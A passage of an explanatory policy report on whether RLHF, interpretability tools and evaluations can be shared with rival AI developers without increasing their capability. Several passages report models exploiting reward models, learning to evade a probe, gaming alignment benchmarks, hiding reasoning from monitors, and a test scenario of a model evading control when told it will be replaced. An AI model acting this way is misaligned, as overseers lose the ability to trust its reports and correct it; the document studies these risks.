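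However, RLHF lowered the model's scores on standard tests of reading comprehension, choosing a sensible ending for a passage, and French-to-English translation. Such losses are called an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced them by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The model then surpassed GPT-3 at choosing endings but still lagged on translation and two reading tests. Raising the drift penalty worked less well, because it reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

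The alignment tax turned out to depend on the size of the model. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment measures did not reduce the performance of large models. The company then tested RLHF on models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Small models did worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and equally well when it did. RLHF on ordinary conversation also made models already trained on code better at programming, presumably because they followed instructions more closely.

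Bai and colleagues warn that experiments on small models alone could mislead researchers about alignment. Such experiments could also mislead a developer deciding whether to share RLHF, because a test on a small model might show that RLHF reduces capability even though it would increase the capability of a rival's large model.

### The dispute over commercial AI

Some critics who worried about AI safety argued that RLHF had made dangerous technology more profitable. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, responded in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers need to solve basic alignment problems before they can make progress on harder ones, and that many of the more ambitious proposals also require a model to learn from costly human judgments.

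Christiano accepted that RLHF makes AI more useful, but thought its commercial importance was still modest, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He thought other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that avoiding it would only have hidden how capable models were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. His rough guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

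Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF so soon. Anthropic was the only other leading laboratory that had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

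Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could talk to it easily and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. In comparisons he had seen, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF was only modestly better than one trained by imitation. The InstructGPT results partly support him. OpenAI's contractors preferred the imitation-trained models to GPT-3 and the RLHF models to both, so imitation accounted for some of the gain.

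Habryka and Christiano eventually found they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka was comparing his $10 billion increase with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano could accept an increase of that size. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI closer by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to 16. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would be roughly four to eight weeks or more.

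Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had been hostile to users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as a sign that imitation alone could not produce a viable product. The guess may be wrong, but the example shows how a method can have commercial value that does not show up in ordinary tests, which do not include thousands of people trying to provoke the model.

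Most of the weeks in these estimates come from publicity and investment, which a government would not create by quietly explaining RLHF to a rival today. For sharing, the more important disagreement is whether others would soon have developed the method anyway. Companies outside the United States later built their own versions, but after ChatGPT had shown how valuable the method was, so their success does not settle whether Christiano was right.

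### From human ratings to checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a computer can produce the score instead of human raters, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one or checking whether a program passes a set of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as an improvement on RLHF because it needs no human feedback.

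The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how powerful it could be. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers describe training a model called R1-Zero with an algorithm named GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 answers and a program scores them. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On a difficult American mathematics contest for high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It learned to check its own work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how to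 reason.

GRPO is a simplified form of PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. PPO usually needs a second large network to predict the reward for an unfinished answer, while GRPO compares the rewards of a group of answers to the same prompt. The other parts of GRPO were already used in RLHF, including the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

DeepSeek then used the same algorithm with both kinds of score. To make the finished R1 pleasant and safe to use, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked for helpfulness and another on 106,000 prompts whose answers were labeled safe or unsafe. An earlier DeepSeek model ranked the helpfulness pairs, so even this step needed few human raters.

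During the last stage of R1's training, which used these preference scores, the model's success rate rose from 62 to 88 percent on one test of chat quality and from 76 to 92 percent on another, but only from 78 to 80 percent on the mathematics contest. This looks like a large gain in usefulness and almost none in reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because the stage also included more mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek had also ranked its helpfulness pairs using the prompt format of one of the chat tests, which may have inflated the model's score on that test.

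The French company Mistral also used one algorithm, GRPO, for both purposes. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the company first applied it to mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, then to general conversation, where an AI judge checked each answer against a written list of criteria. The conversation training maintained the model's scores in science and mathematics and sometimes improved them.

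Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of building a model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek spent more than 10 percent as much on it as on pre-training, and attributes the model's performance gains to it. A laboratory that made RLHF more stable or efficient would therefore probably also have found a better way to train reasoning. RLHF is not the only origin of reasoning models, however, because PPO was a general-purpose algorithm before OpenAI applied it to InstructGPT.

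### What safety training costs a reasoning model

Training a reasoning model to refuse dangerous requests can make its reasoning worse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this by training s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One version of the training data, SafeChain, included long chains of reasoning before each answer, while the other, DirectRefusal, used a short fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal.

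| Safety training | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

The safest version lost almost half its accuracy, perhaps because it had learned to stop thinking early. But on a test of graduate-level science, SafeChain lowered the score of a DeepSeek model of the same size by only one percentage point. A third model lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this sequence of training. They used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so their figures do not measure the effect of RLHF itself on accuracy.

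Later work suggests that developers can avoid most of the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several attempts, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the model undergoes safety training. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train for safety and reasoning together. They define the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if performance does not fall.

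Their method works on the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the weights. If the direction that improves safety partly opposes the one that improves reasoning, the method removes the opposing part:

new safety direction = *s* − (min(0, *s*·*r*) / |*r*|²) *r*

Here *s* is the safety direction and *r* is the reasoning direction. For example, in a model with only two weights, *s* could be (−1, 2) and *r* could be (1, 0). Safety training would then move the first weight in the direction that harms reasoning. The product *s*·*r* is −1, so the formula gives (0, 2), which leaves the first weight unchanged and still moves the second. This prevents a loss of reasoning ability only approximately, because the gradient is accurate only for small steps and a large step can still do harm.

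The team, from Zhejiang University and companies including Alibaba, tested the method on four models. In one with 14 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 66 to 94, while the average score for mathematics, programming and knowledge stayed at about 73. In the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, a score for safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73, while the score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

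Reasoning tests do not measure everything a model loses when it is made safer, though. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines safety cost more broadly, as usefulness lost on harmless requests. By that measure, the loss from Sun and colleagues' method is still large. On harmless prompts chosen because they resemble dangerous ones, the method raised one model's refusal rate from about 5 to 22 percent. When the method was used without extra training on such prompts, the rate was 48 percent.

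The effect of reasoning training on safety also varies. The model that Huang and colleagues studied gave harmful answers 60 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the ordinary model it came from. But *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers improved reasoning without making models less safe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that studies of the alignment tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

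The result of the uplift test for a technique that removes the tax depends on whether the rival already does safety training. Suppose a rival's model scores 63 before safety training and 56 after it, and the sharer offers a technique that keeps the score at 63. If the rival already does the training, the technique raises its model's score by seven points. If the rival has been skipping the training to avoid the loss, the technique makes its model safer without making it more capable. The sharer gains most in the second case, because the rival might otherwise keep using an unsafe model.

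### Which parts could be shared now

The three tests give different answers for the different parts of RLHF.

| Part | Disclosure | Uplift | Fitting | Share now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published algorithm | Nothing new | Almost none | No help needed | Yes, but to little effect |
| Unpublished improvements to it | Reveals how the sharer trains models | Potentially large | May need joint work | No |
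| Helpfulness data | Reveals customers' requests and the model's best answers | Potentially large | Easy at first, but the data ages | No, if a leading model wrote the answers |
| Safety data | Reveals successful attacks | Usually small | Easy at first, but the data ages | Yes, after screening |
| Reward model | Can reveal a whole language model | Depends on what it rewards | Needs regular updating | Only a narrow one built on a public model |
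| Written principles | Reveals priorities, sometimes hazards | Small for rules of conduct | Easy | Yes, except for sensitive grading guides |

The published algorithm would have failed the uplift test when it was new, but an American who explained it to a Chinese laboratory now would tell it nothing new. DeepSeek has published its own settings for GRPO, including the learning rate and the size of the drift penalty. Sun and colleagues ran their safety training of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,024 Chinese-made Ascend chips. Sharing unpublished improvements could still give a rival uplift, because it could use them for reasoning the same day.

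Preference data is easier to divide. Bai and colleagues collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance at judging the other. A rival that received only the harmlessness data would therefore learn little about making a model more helpful. It would have to add its own helpfulness ratings, or its model might refuse too much.

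Anthropic published its helpfulness data in 2022 and hoped that releasing such data would become standard practice. Releasing data from a leading model would be riskier today, because each comparison contains two of the model's answers and a rival could use the better one for distillation. A developer could avoid this by having a public model write both answers and its own raters choose between them. Safety data also needs screening, because it can include prompts that defeated the developer's safeguards and the harmful answers that followed.

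The data also becomes less useful as models change. Anthropic's team collected fresh comparisons and updated its models roughly every week, which significantly improved them. Comparisons between an old model's answers may not help a reward model judge a new model's mistakes. Sharing data once would therefore help less than sharing it regularly.

Sharing a reward model can mean sharing a language model as well as a set of preferences. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model from a trained language model, and DeepSeek gave its helpfulness reward model the same architecture as R1, with an added part to produce the score. Anyone who received the weights of such a model could study it or adapt it for other work. Reward models also become less reliable the longer a model trains against them. DeepSeek applied preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because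 longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

Strong rivals have little need for a shared reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's model judged answers about as well as the best versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that its researchers tested. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they had stopped using conventional reward models trained on large numbers of human ratings. For tasks that a program cannot check, the model itself now judges answers against written criteria, and its developers train it to judge and answer at the same time.

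This change makes the written principles more important. In 2022, OpenAI's labeling instructions guided people, who then produced tens of thousands of rankings. An AI judge can now apply a page of criteria directly, which replaces much of that human ranking. Rules about when to refuse or admit uncertainty reveal little about how a model works, even when the reasons for them are included. A rival's engineers can apply them to their own model without help and rewrite any they dislike. Criteria for judging a good scientific argument or a well-designed program are closer to capability, because a rival can use them to train those skills.

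Some safety criteria are also sensitive because they describe harmful content. For each dangerous prompt, Sun and colleagues had one AI model list the harmful content that an answer might contain, for GPT-4o to check for when judging answers. Such a list for a question about explosives or pathogens could itself help someone cause harm. Whoever shares the criteria could release the general rule against answering such questions and keep the detailed lists private.

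## Whether interpretability tools can be separated from capability

RLHF is hard to separate from capability because it changes the model, whereas an interpretability tool examines a trained model without changing its weights. In this respect it resembles the monitor that American and Russian experts worked on for weapons containers, which stayed outside the warhead. Such a tool would help a laboratory understand its model better without making the model more capable.

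The laboratory's engineers could still use what they learned to build a better model. They might find an idea for a new design or a way to correct the model's training. Published examples can also reveal facts about the sharer's own model.

### How circuit tracing works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. The computation is hard to follow neuron by neuron, since a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Neurons probably respond this way because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them.

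Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this problem that they developed at Anthropic. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of each layer with a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme. Training makes this quantity small:

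loss = Σ |*y* − *ŷ*|² + sparsity penalty

Here *y* is the output of the part being imitated, *ŷ* is the transcoder's imitation, and Σ adds up the errors over all the layers. The penalty grows as more features become active. Without it, the transcoder could imitate the model by using thousands of features at a time, too many for anyone to make sense of.

Researchers then give the model a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones:

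contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

Suppose a Dallas feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a Texas feature has a strength of 0.5 (both numbers are made up). The Dallas feature then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the Texas feature. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so software removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 percent of the explanation.

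*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, using 30 million features. One input was the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". In the resulting graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". Haiku had worked out the state as an intermediate step, although it also used a shortcut. To check the intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku then completed the sentence with "Sacramento".

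The method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also treated attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as fixed. A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) described a way to break attention down too, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Much of the work is manual, because Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels for features more reliable than automatic ones and found no automatic way of grouping features that was good enough. A recipient would therefore need both the software that draws the graphs and people who can read them.

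### Induction heads and new designs

The RAND commentary warns that interpretability can inspire more efficient designs. The best-documented case began with induction heads, which are parts of a model that continue patterns. If a story has mentioned Captain Ahab and the word "Captain" appears again, an induction head makes "Ahab" more likely as the next word. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that this simple ability accounts for most of a model's skill at picking up patterns from its prompt.

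Induction heads rely on attention, which compares every token with all the earlier ones. If a text becomes eight times as long, the comparisons take about 64 times as much work. Designers wanted a replacement that took less work. One candidate was the state space model, which keeps a running summary of the earlier text, so the same increase in length takes only about ten times as much work. But state space models were worse at language, and nobody was sure why.

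In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason using two small tests that Olsson's team had linked to this skill. In the induction test, a model reads a string of letters containing a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In the recall test, the model reads pairs such as *a* 2, *c* 4 and *b* 3, then sees *a* again and must answer 2. Existing state space models did poorly on both tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably remember what had followed a particular token or compare tokens that were far apart, and designed a new layer, H3, to do both.

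They also trained language models of about 125 million parameters and measured their perplexity on ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
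| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention only | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | not reported | 19.6 |

The diagnosis was useful, because H3 closed most of the gap with attention. But the best models were hybrids that kept two attention layers, and the H3 hybrid beat the one using the older Gated State Spaces design by only 0.2. A developer willing to keep those two layers would have gained almost as much from the older design.

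In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues generalized H3, made the tests harder, and used them to identify properties of attention worth copying, such as access to the whole text. Their Hyena model matched a standard model of 335 million parameters with 20 percent less computing power. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena layer ran 100 times as fast as attention.

Mamba, a widely used design from 2023, took part of its layout from H3, and Tri Dao worked on both. Companies such as AI21 Labs and Nvidia then combined Mamba layers with attention in large language models. Designs based on Hyena became best known in biology, where the Evo models use them to process long stretches of DNA. These later designs also contain many ideas unrelated to induction heads, so interpretability contributed only a little to them.

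Still, the case casts some doubt on the separability condition. A description of induction heads doesn't explain how to build a better model, and it would have passed all three tests when Olsson's team published it. But by the end of the same year, Fu and colleagues had used it to design H3.

### Using a model's features to train it

Engineers can also use interpretability to improve a particular model. Lindsey and colleagues changed Haiku's answer by switching features on and off, but the change affected only that answer. A developer who wants a lasting change can use the same internal signals during training.

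*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a model to make up fewer false statements, known as hallucinations. Instead of using a reward model, Goodfire scored answers with probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. If a model writes that a chemist was born in 1871 while its internal activity resembles the pattern that usually accompanies a guess, the answer gets a low score, and training makes similar answers less likely. In a shorter account of the work, also titled *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire reports fewer hallucinations and no unwanted side effects.

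A model that makes up fewer facts is both safer and a better product, so this use of interpretability fails a strict uplift test. The potential uplift extends beyond this application. Prasad and colleagues present features as a way to score answers to open-ended tasks, which a computer often can't check as it can in mathematics and programming. If a model contained a reliable signal of whether an argument was sound, a developer could try to use that signal to train the model to argue better.

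Goodfire has a more ambitious goal, which it calls intentional design. Engineers would predict what a model will learn from each piece of training data, then intervene to change what it learns. A laboratory that could do this would waste less effort on trial and error in all its training, whether for safety or capability.

Training on an interpretability tool may also ruin the tool, as critics warn in the online discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability*. When a developer penalizes every answer that a probe flags, the model can learn to stop guessing, or it can learn to guess in a way the probe misses. Goodfire reports that its probe still worked as a monitor after training, which is encouraging but covers only one behavior. This matters for sharing because a rival could train its model against a shared lie detector and end up with a better product and a detector that no longer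 works.

### What laboratories release and what they keep

Anyone who explains how a private model works has to reveal some facts about it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate circuit tracing with a small research model that completes the acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group". To make the example clear, they had to explain that the model's input marks capital letters with a special "Caps Lock" token. A competitor would learn a minor detail of how Anthropic prepares text.

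Other details would be more valuable to a rival. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at passages that activate it, and publishing passages from a company's private training data would reveal some of that data. Lindsey and colleagues took their passages from public datasets.

Releasing a transcoder trained on a private model would reveal much more. It has one set of features for each layer of the model, and the size of its connections gives the model's width, the number of values that each layer passes on for each token. For a standard design, a competitor could then estimate the number of parameters:

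parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

A model with 40 layers and a width of 5,000 would have about 12 billion parameters. The formula doesn't hold for every design, but even a rough size would help a competitor estimate what the model cost to train and run. The transcoder is also a partial copy of the model. On a sample of ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues replaced part of their small research model with its largest transcoder, and the combination chose the same next token as the full model half the time.

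The main public releases avoid these problems by using models whose weights anyone can already download. Anthropic's researchers published selected graphs from Claude Haiku, advice on building transcoders and the code for displaying the graphs. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) then announced a library that draws such graphs for popular open models. Anthropic has kept Claude's weights private, so outsiders can study the published graphs but can't trace a new prompt through Haiku.

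Google has followed a similar policy. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides tools for every size of Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion parameters, but not for Gemini, Google's stronger commercial model. Building the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The release includes transcoders for individual layers of every Gemma 3 model, but *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that built the tools, lists cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest sizes. The team also warns that tracing circuits in bigger models can require a lot of computing power.

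### The debate over publication

H3 and Hyena helped start an argument among AI safety researchers about whether to keep publishing research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) collected the main positions in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They knew of no attempt to make a network easier to interpret that had also made it more capable, and of only two capability papers with interpretability as a core motivation. But they suspected that there were so few examples because the tools were still poor. Better tools would probably help both safety and capability more.

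Hobbhahn and Chan recommended choosing the audience for a finding according to its risk. A researcher with a fundamental insight into how networks work would first show it to a few trusted people. Methods for detecting a concept inside a model are less risky, and another example of a known kind of circuit is safer still. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a few discoveries will have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five harmless papers can't assume that the sixth will be too.

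Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said he opposed secrecy. He wanted a large field that included academics, some of whom would inevitably be excited about capability, and he thought a strict rule of doing no harm would be unrealistic. He expected that using interpretability to assist RLHF would easily improve both alignment and capability. Goodfire's training method is close to this kind of work.

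Nate Soares preferred a large community whose members would share findings freely with each other, keep them from everyone else and promise not to use them to advance capability. His post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, is more tentative. It gives reasons to keep even interpretability research private, but leaves open whether they outweigh the reasons to publish.

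The deepest disagreement was over whether knowledge about neural networks can be divided into safety and capability. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one researcher compared this knowledge to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. He expected that anyone who understood a network well enough to align it could also improve it, and that improving it would be easier. If he is right, fundamental interpretability findings can never be fully separated from capability, and the only reason they have not yet advanced it is that networks are still poorly understood.

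Another commenter replied that interpretability tools improve through use, as cars did, so secrecy would keep them poor. On this view, it would be worth having capability six months further along in five years than it would otherwise be, if everyone could look inside their models by then. That may be good for the world, but a government would also ask which country gains the six months. The gap between rivals stays the same if both advance equally, but if only the recipient advances, it could catch up completely, since most estimates of the American lead are between two and eight months.

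Both leading interpretability teams have since changed direction. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that Google DeepMind's team has turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and toward solving practical safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, toward monitoring for misbehavior that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

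The change makes some of this work easier to share. Monitoring resembles the detection methods that Hobbhahn and Chan considered less risky, and it is becoming more valuable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more. An explanation of why a model failed is harder to share, because the cause may lie in the data or rewards the developer used in training.

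### Sharing the tool, the findings or the model

A laboratory could share its interpretability work in several forms, which do very differently on the three tests.

| What the recipient gets | Disclosure | Uplift | Fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method and software | Almost nothing about the sharer's models | None from reading a model; some if used in training | Must train its own features and learn to read them |
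| Features trained on a private model | Size, layout and a partial copy | Little without the model's weights | Useless on a different model |
| Findings about common mechanisms | Little | Usually none, occasionally important | No help needed |
| Findings about the cause of a failure | May reveal training data and rewards | Can improve the recipient's training | Depends on how similar the training is |
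| Weights of a private model | Everything in the model | All of its capability | No help needed |

The method and software are the best candidates for sharing, and they also provide most of the value for safety. A Chinese laboratory that wants to know whether its own model is deceiving users needs to examine that model, so it has no use for features trained on Claude. It could run the software without revealing anything. The sharer would still have to accept that the laboratory might use the results to improve its training.

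Developers need to judge each interpretability finding separately. An account of how Haiku adds two numbers reveals little about how to build Haiku, because Anthropic's engineers did not program that procedure and other models may well learn something similar. A finding that a particular mixture of training data makes a model deceptive would be far more useful for safety, but it would also show competitors part of how the developer trains its models. The developer could reduce that problem by reproducing the effect in an open model and publishing only that experiment.

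Skill in using the tools is harder to transfer than software. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their display of the graphs takes some time to learn. An American expert could teach a Chinese team by examining its model with them, but the team would then have to expose the model. Pakistani officials feared similar exposure when American engineers asked about their warheads. American and Chinese researchers could instead practice together on a public model, without either side revealing anything about its private ones. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations wrote a joint review of circuit tracing, and that a public website could by then draw the graphs for Qwen3 4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

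## Whether evaluations can be separated from capability

Most evaluations need only a model's answers and actions, so a tester can run them without examining its internal computations. A question written for one model also usually works on another. Evaluations therefore look easier to share with a rival than RLHF or interpretability tools, but some parts of an evaluation can help the recipient build a more capable model.

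Take an imaginary test of whether a model could break into a company's computer network. It would have six parts.

| Part | In the break-in test |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model get into a protected network without human help? |
| Tasks | 50 simulated networks, each with a password hidden on one machine |
| Scoring | A program that checks whether the model has reported the right password |
| Elicitation | Instructions, hacking tools and up to ten attempts at each network |
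| Software | A program that starts each simulation, passes messages to the model and records what happens |
| Results | The score, the records and an explanation of where the model failed |

### Measuring a model without improving it

This test doesn't change the model. Its developer might learn that it got into 12 of the 50 networks, but the model would be no better at getting into the next one. For this reason, Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on evaluations is unlikely to advance the most capable AI directly.

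Shared tests would also let rivals compare their results. If an American laboratory reported that its model got into 30 percent of its test networks, and a Chinese laboratory reported 60 percent for a different set, nobody could tell which model was more dangerous, because the Chinese networks might have been easier. If both laboratories used the same tasks, scoring and elicitation, each government could interpret the other's figures and build on them.

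A hard test can still affect capability indirectly by giving developers a target. A team that wants a better hacking model can use the break-in test to keep the changes that raise the score and drop the others, instead of guessing which ones helped. The same effect is useful when a test measures safety. If Chinese and American companies competed to have the model that lies to users least often, both countries would benefit.

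The question alone gives a recipient little of this help, since any government can think to ask whether AI could break into a network. The tasks and scoring turn that question into a number that engineers can work to improve.

### How a test becomes a training exercise

A model can also learn directly from tasks that a program scores. DeepSeek trained R1 by having it attempt each problem 16 times and scoring the attempts. A developer could apply the same method to the 50 simulated networks, using the password check as the score. The developer would then have a training environment for hacking without having written any tasks.

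How much the model learns depends on the difficulty. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same score and training has no reason to favor any of them. For a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶

In 16 attempts at a task, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average has a 1.6 percent chance of producing a success to learn from, while one that succeeds once in ten has an 81 percent chance. A very hard test is therefore almost useless for training when it first appears, but becomes useful as models begin to pass it. Tasks that are harmless to share today may no longer be harmless next year.

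Researchers already reuse test designs in this way. In SWE-bench, a model must fix bugs in real open-source software, and a program checks each fix by running the software's own tests. In 2025, a group that included SWE-bench's creators released SWE-smith, which makes similar tasks for training by putting new bugs into working software. The group made about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 5,000 successful attempts at such tasks, solved 40 percent of the problems in a checked version of SWE-bench.

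The training tasks were new, so the model had not simply memorized the answers to the test. The design of SWE-bench was more useful for training than its particular questions. Similarly, a recipient would soon exhaust 50 simulated networks, but a program that generated such networks could supply as many exercises as the recipient wanted.

It is harder to show that a developer trained a model on the test itself. DeepSeek came close to doing this in 2025, when it ranked R1's training answers using the prompt format of a public chat test. The evidence from 2026 is less direct. In the US government's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American model by much more on a private programming test than on a public science test. Training aimed at public tests would produce this pattern, but so would a real weakness in that kind of programming.

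Training on a safety test creates a different problem, because it can ruin the test. A model might learn to behave well in situations that resemble the test and misbehave elsewhere. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game them. A rival could make a shared alignment test worthless even if it gained no capability from it. The sharer can guard against this by holding back some tasks of equal difficulty. If the rival's model passes 95 percent of the shared tasks but 60 percent of the withheld ones, its developer has probably trained it on the shared tasks.

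### Elicitation can improve a model immediately

Test tasks improve a model only if it is trained on them, but a good elicitation technique can work as soon as someone types it in. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave an InstructGPT model a set of arithmetic word problems, and it solved 18 percent of them. When they added the sentence "Let's think step by step", it solved 79 percent. Bucknall and colleagues use this instruction as their example of elicitation that also increases capability, and note that some reasoning models' standing instructions now include it. Anyone who shared it with a rival as testing advice would also have improved the rival's product.

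Repeated attempts are another form of elicitation. If a model gets into a network on 20 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. An attacker benefits from this just as a tester does, because both can easily tell when a break-in has worked. A lawyer who asks for ten versions of a contract gains less, since someone still has to pick the best one.

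Withholding elicitation techniques can also be dangerous. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has promised to add safeguards if its model breaks into 40 percent of the test networks. With poor prompts and tools, the model breaks into only 15 percent, so the laboratory releases it without the added safeguards. Criminals then find better prompts and reach 50 percent. By keeping its techniques secret, an American laboratory protected part of its lead, but it also left its rival with a test that underestimated what the model could do.

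The sharer could give the rival a form of negative guidance, saying that 15 percent looks too low for a model of that kind without explaining the techniques. This might be enough for a laboratory that can find better techniques itself, but a less skilled one would know only that its result was wrong.

The uplift also shrinks once a technique becomes common. Telling a leading Chinese laboratory today to make its model think step by step would add nothing, because reasoning models already learn this in training. The techniques worth protecting are unpublished ones that still improve the latest models.

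### Tests that contain secrets

Some tests of dangerous capabilities contain knowledge that would be dangerous even without AI. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an expert might ask the model how to get past a step where amateurs usually fail. The question identifies the step, and the scoring guide contains the solution. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons could leak information that matters to national security.

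Sharing tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks can reveal the sharer's own weaknesses. A realistic test of whether AI could shut down an American power grid would have to resemble that grid, including its old equipment and unpatched software. Giving such a test to China would be unwise even if it could not improve Chinese models.

Many other tests contain no such secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals concentrate on subjects such as whether a model produces false or biased content. Sheehan gives two examples of tests worth sharing. The first, of whether a model can discover new pathogens, needs secret or hazardous expertise. For the second, of whether a model evades its operator's control, a tester can write a simulated office job in which the model learns that someone plans to replace it. That scenario contains no information about weapons.

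### Sharing the software and the scores

The software that runs a test is the easiest part to share. In 2024 the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, released a free program for this, Inspect. A tester supplies Inspect with a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that prompts the model and gives it tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Inspect then runs the tasks and keeps a record. The sensitive material goes into the dataset, solver and scorer, so a tester can use Inspect without sharing any of them.

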